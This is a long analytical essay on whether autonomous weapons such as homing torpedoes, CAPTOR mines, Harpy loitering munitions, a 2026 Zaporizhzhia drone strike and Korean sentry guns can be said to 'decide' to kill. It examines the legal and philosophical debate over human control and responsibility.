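# Can Machines Decide to Kill? The Dispute over Decision-Making in Autonomous Weapons

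## The claim that machines do not decide, and what "decide" can mean

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons for decades, mainly against incoming missiles. Since the early 2010s, lawyers, philosophers, soldiers and diplomats have argued over whether armies may use them to kill people. Much of the argument is about the word "decide". Opponents say that the weapon decides whom to kill, and some of their critics reply that it does not make decisions at all.

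Kevin Jon Heller, who teaches international law in Copenhagen and has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, flatly denies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that killer robots "decide" at all. He argues that they carry out targeting rules that people programmed into them before activation, so when one of them kills, the decision to kill was made by whoever chose what kinds of people and objects it would attack. He insists that this is more than a quibble over words. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist he quotes, concludes that if the weapon never made the decision, nobody can have delegated the decision to it.

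Campaigners, by contrast, describe machines as making decisions. Stop Killer Robots, in *Military and killer robots*, warns of "machines making decisions over who to kill", and Human Rights Watch objects to machines making "life-and-death determinations". A panel moderator at the Red Cross movement's international conference in October 2024 also said, speaking for herself, that the idea of giving machines the power to make such decisions horrified her. Her panellist, Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replied that these weapons are "extensions of human will", and that if they are monstrous then so are we.

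Governments have made a related point about responsibility. War Room, the US Army War College's journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks as saying, when she was US deputy secretary of defense, that there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". Her statement doesn't specify whether a human or a machine picked the target.

*A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, in Hindustan Times, summarises a New York Times investigation of an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station, with no radio link to any of them. Software aboard one drone chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded against an apartment building, killing three people. "Machines are making decisions to strike," said Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence. Vadym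 Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, called the same drone a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The two men could describe the drone in these different ways while agreeing on every fact about it.

### How an autonomous weapon works

Designs differ a good deal, but the sequence is roughly this:

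1. A person activates the weapon, usually after fixing where it will search and for how long.
2. Its sensors collect data, such as radar returns, camera images, heat or sound.
3. Software compares the data with a target profile, the stored description of what the weapon should attack.
4. The comparison yields a score, and the software checks the score against a threshold that somebody set beforehand.
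5. Above the threshold the weapon engages. Below it, the search goes on.

Heller quotes the lawyer Tim McFarland, who condenses the last three steps into one line of pseudocode: if the camera image matches a database image with a probability above 95%, aim and fire; otherwise, keep searching.

A person designates a target differently with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle or an ordinary guided missile. As Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) describe it in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, soldiers pointed at their targets for centuries, whereas an autonomous weapon's target is whatever satisfies a rule written in advance. The person who activates the weapon therefore specifies a class of targets, and what the sensors later detect determines the particular target.

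An engineer can write a profile by hand, for instance as the radar signature of a known type of missile battery, or the makers can train image-recognition software to extract the pattern from many pictures of a thing. Investigators found the second kind in Zaporizhzhia, on an unencrypted computer module that held terrain images for navigation and code specifying what the drone's makers had trained it to attack. People choose the category and the examples for a trained profile, but nobody writes down which features make something a propane tank.

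A 95% threshold does not mean that 95% of attacks hit the right kind of thing. For example, a drone might fly over a road that carries 1,000 civilian lorries and 10 tanks. If its software wrongly scored 1% of the lorries above the threshold and correctly scored 9 of the tanks above it, a drone free to attack everything above the threshold would attack 10 lorries and 9 tanks. Raising the threshold would spare some lorries but miss more tanks. Somebody has to choose the balance between those errors, and a writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point calls the setting of such parameters arguably the most consequential point of human intervention. However, the person who set the threshold may never have seen the mix of traffic on the road that day.

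### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by the human's place in this sequence. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a pistol, which needs a finger on the trigger. With a human *on the loop*, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a driver can take over from cruise control. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without anyone intervening after activation. The entry's example is a sentry gun that fires on anything that moves in its sector.

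The loop categories overlap. A commander who can switch the sentry gun on can also switch it off, so she is arguably on the loop. *Warfare* concedes that the difference is one of degree, and classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down missiles and rockets, may also allow for human control, but no person monitors and reacts nearly as fast as they do. The US Department of Defense avoids the difficulty by counting a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that states have not agreed on the loop terms as legal classes. Asking how many seconds a supervisor has, what she can see, and whether she has a working radio link, which was absent over Zaporizhzhia,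 is more informative.

### How far such weapons are in use

Estimates depend on how one defines autonomy. The monitoring project Autonomous Weapons Watch found that by August 2026 no weapon in routine operational use ran fully autonomously from radar detection to the hit, according to Vesti.bg's *ООН предупреди за оръжия, които могат да убиват без човешка намеса* (2026). Phalanx seems to contradict this finding unless "fully" excludes weapons with a crew standing by. In the common arrangement in Ukraine, now routine on both sides, an operator picks the target and software steers the drone through the last seconds, when jamming may have cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but this figure doesn't show how often software chose the target. The ministry added that a human makes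 the decision to use the technology.

Drones that pick their own targets also exist, in smaller numbers. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that Russia fielded one, the V2U, in early 2025, and that variants from late that year had no hardware for outside communication. She has no reliable count, but reports suggest that the much broader group of drones that use AI for recognition, navigation or guidance makes up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed. Ukraine has tested its own. The Ukrainian outlet Censor.net reports in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that it killed no civilians, a claim that rests only on his word.

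Even the Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, if the findings hold up. McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy, since operators had chosen the area. Rzeczpospolita notes that a missing antenna does not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly a preset route. The case for autonomous targeting therefore rests mostly on the drone's code.

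### Four senses of "decision"

The weakest sense of "decide" is *selection*, in which a system's output determines which of several options happens. A thermostat does this when it turns the boiler on as the room drops to 18 degrees, without anyone in the house choosing the moment.

An autonomous weapon does it as well, so in this sense the claim that machines do not decide is false. The comparison with the profile settles whether the weapon fires, and at which object. Heller more or less grants this when he describes the weapon's "selection of targets" as a function of its programming. So it is, and so is the thermostat's switching. The admission is also fairly cheap, since nobody loses sleep over thermostats. (It also does not follow that a weapon selects everyone it kills. Over Zaporizhzhia the software most likely selected propane tanks, and three people died because the drone missed them.)

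Mark Gubrud, a physicist and critic of these weapons, bases an objection on selection alone. He says in Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots* that a person may have programmed a system and may approve of its outputs without controlling it when it produces them. One can accept this without believing the machine has a mind.

*Reasoned choice* is a much more demanding sense of "decide", in which an agent forms an intention in the light of reasons. For example, a woman is unsure whether to take a job in another city. She weighs the pay against the friends she would leave, and makes up her mind to go. The philosopher Alfred Mele similarly describes deciding as a mental act of forming an intention, which settles the agent's uncertainty about what to do. Nothing in McFarland's line of code resembles that. Ganascia and colleagues object for this reason to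 the term "killer robot", which suggests a machine with an intention to kill and even an awareness of it. They note that nobody calls a missile a "killer missile" when it kills someone.

If "decide" means to make a reasoned choice, Heller is right that weapons that match sensor data to a profile do not decide. His charge that critics mistake machines for people fits Armin Krishnan, whom he quotes as saying that the capacity to decide to kill raises a weapon from a mere object to a subject capable of morally meaningful action. It fits Stop Killer Robots less well, since the campaign objects that people lose control over what happens and why. A rule about 95% matches does not help settle whether a more elaborate machine could ever form an intention.

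A *decision in law* is an act that the law treats as someone's decision, with the duties and liability that follow. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it has usually agreed to clause 14. People can therefore make a decision in law about something they never considered. In this sense, "a human has decided to kill" might be true of an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, even if the officer never thought about the particular victim. Hicks's remark about responsibility also concerns this sense of "decision".

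How the law should assign blame is less clear. Crimes generally require a guilty mind, which a weapon lacks, and *Warfare* suggests that the person who switched it on is a better candidate for blame than the tool. But it adds that blaming that person may look unfair when the machine did something unpredictable. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm.

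The remaining sense is *judgement*, the weighing of considerations that no fixed rule settles. A son who wonders whether his 84-year-old father should still drive has to weigh the danger on the road against his father's independence, and a score can't do that for him. *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) states that autonomous weapons have "significant decision-making power" and yet cannot make ethical choices. These claims are consistent if the first is about selection and the second is about judgement.

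Heller's premise can work against him. If the weapon judges nothing, and its operators never saw the scene in which it fired, then perhaps nobody judged that scene. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations rapporteur on unlawful killings, wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time force is in question. Heller answers that people decided earlier, when they chose the class of targets. The two sides disagree about whether a judgement made in advance about a class can substitute for a judgement about the particular case.

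### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

That disagreement matters in practice because three rules of international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in armed conflict, require someone to assess an attack.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Recognition software can help meet this requirement by matching a tank to a target profile, but Ganascia and colleagues observed in 2018 that such software could not assess the situation around the tank, such as whether civilians were present. A petrol station is harder to classify because it becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A camera image of a propane tank does not show either.

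*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Human Rights Watch (2016) stresses that commanders make this comparison both when they plan a battle and during it, when they consider whether to break off an attack. One critic it quotes has no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to estimate the likelihood of harm to nearby civilians, but is much more doubtful that machines will soon be able to estimate military advantage. Destroying the same tank can bring a large advantage on the morning of an assault and almost none after the garrison has surrendered. Even with both estimates, someone must still judge how much harm is excessive.

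*Precautions* are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty presupposes that someone can notice the problem and act on it. The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone could make any checks they liked before launch, but they had no way to call off the attack afterwards.

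## A homing torpedo: who decides when a person names only a class of targets

Sailors fired weapons at unseen targets, with no way to recall them, long before anyone trained software to recognize objects in images. Heller rests part of his case on two such Cold War weapons, the Mark 46 torpedo and the CAPTOR mine. He says militaries have long used weapons like these without ethical objection. If it was acceptable to sink whichever submarine came within range, he sees no reason to object when a newer weapon attacks whichever tank or radar fits its target profile.

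### A torpedo, a mine and a weapon that hunts radars

The Mark 46 is a lightweight anti-submarine torpedo that crews launch from helicopters, other aircraft and surface ships. According to Military Periscope's *Mk 46 anti-submarine torpedo*, engineers developed it in the late 1950s to counter nuclear-powered submarines, and it became a NATO standard. In Heller's example, a helicopter crew picks up a sonar contact and fires a Mark 46, which seeks out any submarine within its range.

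That example helps him less than it seems to. The American defence analysts Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* how crews use homing torpedoes, beginning with the German Wren of the Second World War. The Wren ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on a pair of hydrophones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submariners found a ship, fired at it, and relied on the hydrophones to correct their aim. Firing into the open sea in the hope that a ship would turn up would have wasted a torpedo. Similarly, a helicopter crew that drops a Mark 46 torpedo on a sonar contact means to sink the submarine it has just detected, even if the torpedo might home in on a nearer one.

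CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is a better example, and it contained a version of the same torpedo. According to Military Periscope, each mine also held a threat analyzer, a library of acoustic signatures and an anchor. Aircraft or submarines laid the mines in deep water. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how they operated in Work (2021), *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. The mine's sonar pointed upwards, and the system ignored surface ships. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the submarine. Sondheimer (1974), *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, a US Navy patent for a weapon of this type, also includes an active transducer that helps to classify a possible target after passive equipment detects it and before the casing opens.

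The crew that laid a CAPTOR mine did not know which submarine would pass over it, or when. Scharre and Horowitz therefore consider such mines closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines, which explode where they lie. The Mark 46 torpedo was no more capable inside the mine than when launched from a helicopter, but only a helicopter crew had a particular submarine in mind when it launched one.

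Work rates CAPTOR's risk of hitting the wrong target as extremely low. There were no civilian objects underwater, he says, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and keep away. Heller, who cites him, emphasises the mine's ability to tell friendly signatures from enemy ones. In Work's account, people did part of that sorting by keeping friendly submarines out of the minefields.

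The Israeli Harpy also attacks a class of target, radars on land. It is a *loitering munition*, which flies a search pattern over an area until its sensor finds something that fits the target profile, then dives into it. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour for up to 90 kilometres, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Its crew has to know of a particular radar before firing, or the missile will probably run out of fuel without finding one. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air. Its sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's, because the extra flying time allows a crew to launch it without a particular radar in mind.

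Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes Harpy-class munitions among the weapons with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. Newer munitions can search for more complicated targets. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes how engineers can train an algorithm on images of Russian tanks, put it aboard a loitering munition and send the munition to an area to look for them. In that case, however, people supply examples of tanks instead of writing rules for recognising one.

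### The rule-execution argument

Heller's argument that people make the decisions in all these cases runs roughly as follows:

1. Before activation, people give the weapon its targeting rules.
2. Once active, the weapon only carries out those rules, so its selection of a target is always a function of its programming.
3. Something that only carries out other people's rules is an instrument of their will, and does not itself decide.
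4. So when the weapon kills, a human has decided to kill, namely whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would target.

Complicated software often behaves in ways its makers did not foresee. Tim McFarland, the lawyer whose line of pseudocode Heller borrows, argues that the machine is still following its programming. People may not have programmed a precise response to every situation, but they did program a method for arriving at one. In his view, the machine remains a tool whether or not anyone foresaw its behaviour, or even could have. This seems right about the machine, but it is harder to accept that behaviour nobody could have foreseen expresses somebody's will.

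The statement that selection is a function of programming is also incomplete. Two CAPTOR mines with identical programming would attack different submarines if different submarines passed over them. The people who set the rules did not control which submarines those would be, because that depended on when and where the Soviet navy sailed.

This limits what Heller can conclude about the people, though it doesn't show that the mine decided anything. Suppose a teacher announces that anyone who arrives after nine will get a detention, and on Thursday the only late pupil is Tom, whose bus broke down. She has decided to punish late arrivals, but she has not yet considered whether to punish Tom. Similarly, "a human decided to kill" can mean that someone decided that hostile submarines in this stretch of water should be sunk, or that someone decided to sink this particular one. The rule-execution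 argument shows only that someone made the first decision.

Heller's supporting quotations have the same limit. He says that even Robert Sparrow, a firm opponent of these weapons, admits that people do the deciding. But Sparrow wrote only that one might think of a robot as a tool by which one person tries to kill another, "albeit an indeterminate other". Heller also cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who agree that people settled beforehand whatever deliberation goes on inside the machine. Yet they reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Heller's, arguing that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law of war obliges attackers to exercise discretion.

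Scharre and Horowitz take more care over the word. They define an autonomous weapon as one meant to find and attack targets that no person has specifically decided on. They deliberately never apply "decision" to what the weapon does, because that might raise "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". Heller cites their practice as support, and it does support his denial that weapons decide. But on their definition no person has decided on the specific target either, so nobody has. (The practice is a little fragile. They also suggest the name "self-targeted weapons", on the ground that the weapon itself is "choosing" the target.)

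The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition finds its own vehicle. The Pentagon calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, although Work notes that from a higher altitude the bomb can cover groups spread over 15 acres. Scharre and Horowitz argue that whether a person has chosen the targets depends on what the crew knows before launch, not on the size of the area. The bomb's munitions stay in the air so briefly that a crew must already know that these vehicles are there, whereas a crew can launch a Harpy without knowing whether there is a radar within 100 kilometres.

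### Five radars and a hundred other objects

An invented example helps show who chose what. An officer sends loitering munitions into an area that holds 5 enemy radars and 100 other objects, such as weather radars and airport equipment. The munitions examine and score each object once, and there are enough of them to attack every object that scores above a set threshold.

At one setting of the threshold, the munitions attack 90% of the radars and 1% of everything else. The officer can expect 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct attacks and 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong one. At a stricter setting, they attack 70% of the radars and 0.1% of the rest, which gives 3.5 correct attacks and 0.1 wrong ones. On average, the looser setting produces one more correct attack and 0.9 more wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 63% at the looser setting and 10% at the stricter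 one.

The officer (or an engineer, if she can't change the setting) made a serious decision when choosing the class of targets and how many mistakes to accept to hit one more radar. Heller is right that no machine made that decision. But nobody chose which radar would escape or which weather radar, if any, would be destroyed. The one that escaped may have been switched off for repairs that morning.

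As with the lorries and tanks on the road, the number of mistakes also depends on what else is in the area. With 1,000 other objects instead of 100, the expected number of wrong attacks at the looser setting is 10. That number nearly doubles if the munitions stay up long enough to examine everything twice and the errors on the second look are independent of those on the first. The Pentagon had a similar worry about LOCAAS, a munition developed after the Gulf War of 1991 to hunt for missile launchers in a box of 62 square miles. Although LOCAAS succeeded in tests, Work says the department never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search area or the length of the mission grew.

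The wrong attacks are a problem for the rule-execution argument because two rules are involved. The officer's rule is to attack enemy radars, while the software's is to attack whatever scores above the threshold. When a weather radar scores above the threshold and a munition destroys it, the attack complies with the software's rule but violates the officer's. Heller attributes the decision to whoever determined which kinds of objects the weapon would target, but nobody determined that it would target weather radars.

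He could reply that the officer accepted this risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss. I think that's his best reply, and it might well be enough to hold her responsible. Work argues that people must take responsibility for the uncertainty in a weapon's behaviour and for the range of outcomes. But accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying each weather radar is different from deciding to destroy one.

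### Intent and the particular attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, objects to the gap between what the commander intends and what the weapon hits. In a passage that Heller quotes at length, its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says that a commander using an ordinary weapon can specify an armoured vehicle, at a particular street corner, now, whereas one using an autonomous weapon specifies a technical signature, an area in square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours. The paper says it can therefore be argued that she is not applying her intent to each specific attack. The ICRC's companion blog post, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), says it is not enough that humans developed, deployed and activated the weapon.

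The objection concerns how much the person settled, and that varies a good deal between weapons:

| Weapon or tactic | Target the person specifies | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 46 on a sonar contact | The submarine just detected | Near the contact | Straight away |
| CAPTOR mine | Any hostile submarine | Around the mine | Whenever one passes |
| HARM missile | One known radar | Where the radar is | Within about 5 minutes |
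| Harpy | Any radar that fits the profile | A wide search area | Some time in the next few hours |
| Artillery barrage | Whatever is in the area | A chosen area | Now |

The barrage is in the table because Heller uses it as his main counterexample. Armies have many tactics in which soldiers fire without a specific target. In *reconnaissance by fire*, they shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him move or shoot back. *Barrage fire* fills a volume of space. *Distributed fire* spreads shots over an area, sometimes because nobody knows exactly where the enemy is. These soldiers intend to attack a space, and they presume that anything they hit there is a legitimate military objective. Heller argues that if intent had to attach to each particular target, these tactics would be forbidden too. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist Heller cites, finds it puzzling that people accept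 general targeting from artillery batteries and homing torpedoes but reject it from autonomous weapons.

This seems to me a good answer to anyone who thinks a soldier must always know which individual target he is attacking. It doesn't answer the ICRC's whole passage, which also mentions place and time. A barrage crew chooses both, while a Harpy crew specifies the kind of target quite narrowly but leaves the place and time much more open.

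Suppose that, instead of sending the munitions, the officer shells the whole area and destroys a fifth of everything in it. She would destroy 1 radar and 20 other objects, compared with 4.5 radars and 1 other object if she used the munitions at the looser setting. If what matters is hitting the things she meant to hit, the munitions tie the outcome much more closely to her intent. Baker makes the related point that a well-designed autonomous weapon lets people add conditions to an attack that would otherwise saturate an area with explosives.

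However, shelling an area that holds 100 civilian objects would be very hard to justify. Soldiers may presume that whatever they hit is a legitimate objective only if they have good reason to think so, for instance because scouts have watched a ridge all morning and seen only enemy troops. They then know enough about the area that they don't need to identify the particular target. An officer who sends a Harpy over a wide area may not know it that well, so she depends on the target profile to keep the weapon from attacking anything else. CAPTOR's operators had both a narrow profile and an ocean depth with no civilians in it. Heller's best example of an uncontroversial autonomous weapon therefore worked in unusually favourable conditions.

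### Deciding in advance and deciding in the moment

In a symposium on Heller's article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schwarz and Renic agree with him that machines do not decide as people do. They object that a machine takes over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement. They also question whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment, given that, as Heller admits, nobody can know beforehand every target the weapon will engage.

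They say his naval examples, CAPTOR and the Mark 46, are not comparable to the AI-enabled weapons that most concern critics. Those weapons, they argue, will identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and act with far more autonomy. That is a fair warning about how such weapons may develop. But Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its independence from a human controller as separate matters, and I think this case shows why. A simple mine can leave the particular target as undecided as a complex drone does. Complexity adds doubt about the class. The officer may not know whether software trained on pictures of tanks will also attack a tractor towing a long pipe, and if she doesn't, it becomes less clear that she chose the class.

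Schwarz and Renic respond to the case of reconnaissance by fire by distinguishing knowledge of a target's characteristics from an understanding of what a human target is and what it means to kill one. Soldiers who fire into a wood without knowing who is there still understand what they are doing and can take responsibility for it, whereas an autonomous weapon can do neither.

This is true, but Heller would compare the soldier with the person who launched the weapon, not with the weapon itself, and he sees no reason to doubt that she understands the gravity of what she has done. She may never see the people who die, but the same is true of an artillery crew firing from many kilometres away. To answer him, Schwarz and Renic must also argue that somebody has to exercise this understanding at the time of the attack, not only beforehand.

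I find that claim somewhat plausible. When Tom turns up late and explains about the bus, the teacher can let him off. A soldier firing into a wood can stop if a child runs out. The officer who launched a Harpy two hours ago can't call off the attack if she has no link to it. Someone who decides in the moment can use whatever information has arrived since the plan was made, and can still choose not to attack.

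But this advantage does not clearly separate autonomous weapons from others. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a cruise missile can take several hours to reach its target, and the people who control it may have no up-to-date view of the target before it hits. A person may have picked the exact building, but a school bus may have parked outside since. Conversely, an autonomous weapon that attacks ten seconds after launch leaves little time for anything to change. If the worry is that decisions go out of date, the time between launch and attack matters more than whether a person picked the individual target.

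Heller's *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* closes the symposium. He quotes his critics' question about programming in advance and complains that they don't explain why human agency in each decision to kill would keep war from becoming barbaric. He would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers. All weapons and all soldiers make errors, he says, and if the unpredictable errors of machines kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of people, he doesn't see what moral argument remains against using the machines. He guesses that his critics want a human involved because only a human can choose not to kill, but he thinks sparing people who could lawfully be killed is more likely to make war worse than better.

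Heller's challenge about civilian deaths is serious, and anyone who would reject a weapon even if it saved many civilians needs to answer it. But Schwarz and Renic had asked whether deciding in advance is the same as deciding in the moment, and Heller replies, in effect, that it doesn't matter unless more people die. One could accept this entirely and still hold that nobody decided to kill the particular victim. His reply also makes the rule-execution argument less important, because if a weapon's record is what makes it permissible, then a weapon with a good record is permissible whoever made the decision. Heller does not return to area fire, so he never says whether he accepts Schwarz and Renic's point about what soldiers understand.

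### Advance control directives

People who use these weapons have to decide some things beforehand, but whether they can decide enough is disputed. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues strictly that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* takes a more permissive view, defining human control as whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the applicable legal and ethical limits.

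In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a procedure for deciding beforehand, modelled on the *advance care directive* in medicine. In a care directive, a patient records which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, she would refuse if she could no longer speak for herself. Her decision governs what other people do later, when her life may depend on it. In an *advance control directive*, a commander would likewise record what he authorises an autonomous system to do after he has lost contact with it, or when it acts too fast for him to follow. The commander who signed the directive would remain responsible for the result.

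A signature would not be enough. Devitt sets three conditions, which she draws from accounts of moral responsibility:

- **Autonomy.** The commander must decide freely. If his staff showed him only the facts that suited their agenda, the decision isn't properly his.
- **Knowledge.** He needs expert analysis of the possible outcomes and how likely they are, in enough detail to imagine the situations that the system may meet.
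- **Capability.** He must be able to reason about hypothetical cases and probabilities, and must know how the system works, including the conditions under which it halts.

Commanders would gain much of this in simulations. Engineers would slow down a system that normally acts in a fraction of a second, so that a commander could work through each step, and speed up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean. The directive would also have to cover what the system will not do. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help, even if helping gives away its position.

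In the radar example, a proper directive would at least require the officer to know that she should expect one wrong attack, and that this estimate depends on there being 100 other objects in the area. That would be better than knowing only that the munitions "attack radars".

But Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that nobody had discussed. She warns that anyone who plans to use autonomous systems in a confusing conflict should take this evidence seriously. She hopes machines will be easier to constrain than illnesses, because it may be possible to plan acceptably for a limited set of functions and a machine will not revise the agreed plan.

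I'm less sure that this last feature is an advantage. A doctor or relative reads a care directive and can ask whether the patient would have wanted it to apply to this infection, which will probably clear up in a week. The directive guides their judgement but does not replace it. An advance control directive goes to a machine because no person will be there to interpret it. The two also differ in consent, because the patient signs for her own treatment and the commander signs for attacks on other people.

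The officer could put some of the missing judgement into the directive by requiring the munitions to break off if they detect more than 150 objects, since her estimate of one wrong attack would no longer hold. This would protect the weather radars in a crowded area, but not a hospital that had borrowed an army radar van for the van's generator, unless somebody had anticipated that case.

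## A sentry gun on the Korean border: whether the choice to kill can be handed to a machine

An officer who launches a Harpy may lose contact with it, so she has to make any decisions about its use beforehand. A sentry gun, by contrast, stays where its owners installed it, and a soldier in a control room can use its cameras to watch anyone it detects. The owners can therefore choose whether that soldier has to do anything before the gun fires. Two South Korean companies and their customers have faced this choice.

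### The SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II

Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 for the demilitarized zone, the heavily fortified strip about 250 kilometres long between South and North Korea. According to Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), the gun uses low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software to spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. It can call out a warning and recognise some gestures of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. If the intruder does not surrender, its light machine gun can hit him from up to 800 metres away. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* gives a much shorter detection range of 500 metres with a colour camera.

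Velez-Green says that because there are no civilians in the zone, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human being there as an enemy. They thus avoided the hardest part of recognition, which is telling civilians from enemies. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the gun then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code.

Accounts conflict over whether the sentry gun can fire without a human command. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from this that the robot can make that decision, but the evidence is thin because Yoo could have said the same about a gun with no automatic mode. Velez-Green also cites a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research, which confirms that the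 gun has an autonomous function, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who agrees that it does.

A Samsung spokesman denied this in 2010, saying that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The company's sales literature, which IFSEC Global quotes in *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, also calls the gun a "remote controlled system". Velez-Green concludes that outsiders can't be sure. He adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, plausibly because of the bad press about killer robots on the border. If so, the denials are less credible, but they still aren't evidence that the gun had an automatic mode.

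The record is clearer for the Super aEgis II, a larger turret from the South Korean firm DoDAAM. Jungsuk Park, a senior research engineer there, says in *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016) that the original version had an auto-firing system. All the firm's customers then asked for safeguards because they worried that the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the turret's firing ability and then manually permit it to shoot.

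Other descriptions make the gun sound more independent. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among its features, and IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* says it autonomously detects and fires at people up to 3 kilometres away. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) says it takes out targets "without human mediation", but also mentions the password. These accounts may all be accurate if the turret has several modes. The password alone would not show that a human approves each shot, because an operator who enters it at the start of a shift has only armed the gun. Park's "manual input" is a real confirmation step only if the operator must give it again for each person the gun detects.

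### What the confirmation step changes

Suppose a man walks south out of the trees at two in the morning. He may be a commando, or a conscript who wants to defect. (Most North Korean refugees travel through China instead, according to Velez-Green, but a defector could still cross here.) The gun detects a human being, classifies him as an enemy, calls out a warning and detects no raised hands. If the gun needs confirmation, it won't fire until a soldier presses a key. Without that step, the software's output determines whether he is shot, even though the cameras, program and ammunition are the same.

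With a human on the loop, the gun fires unless the soldier stops it. This differs from a confirmation step in what happens when he does nothing, though the two can seem to give him nearly the same control. Suppose the guns detect 100 people whom he would spare if he had a proper look, but in 10 cases he is busy with another screen and looks too late. The guns shoot those 10 people, who would have lived if firing had required his confirmation.

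Velez-Green prefers the veto for military reasons. Attacks at several points could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and a sniper could escape in the split second that approval takes. He admits that an operator would probably be too late to save the first people a gun wrongly attacked, though the operator could switch it off before it attacked more. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence who has spoken for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Army Technology that he would not call a veto alone meaningful human control. He thinks that before every attack, a human has to deliberate on whether the targets are legitimate.

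### Delegating to something that does not decide

Deane-Peter Baker thinks it is nonsense to say that an army which removes the key has delegated the soldier's decision to the gun, because nobody can delegate a decision to something that makes none. He is right about the SGR-A1 if "decision" means reasoned choice. But if it means selection, the gun does make one, because its output determines whether the man is shot. Baker's argument also works better for some of the things people delegate than for others.

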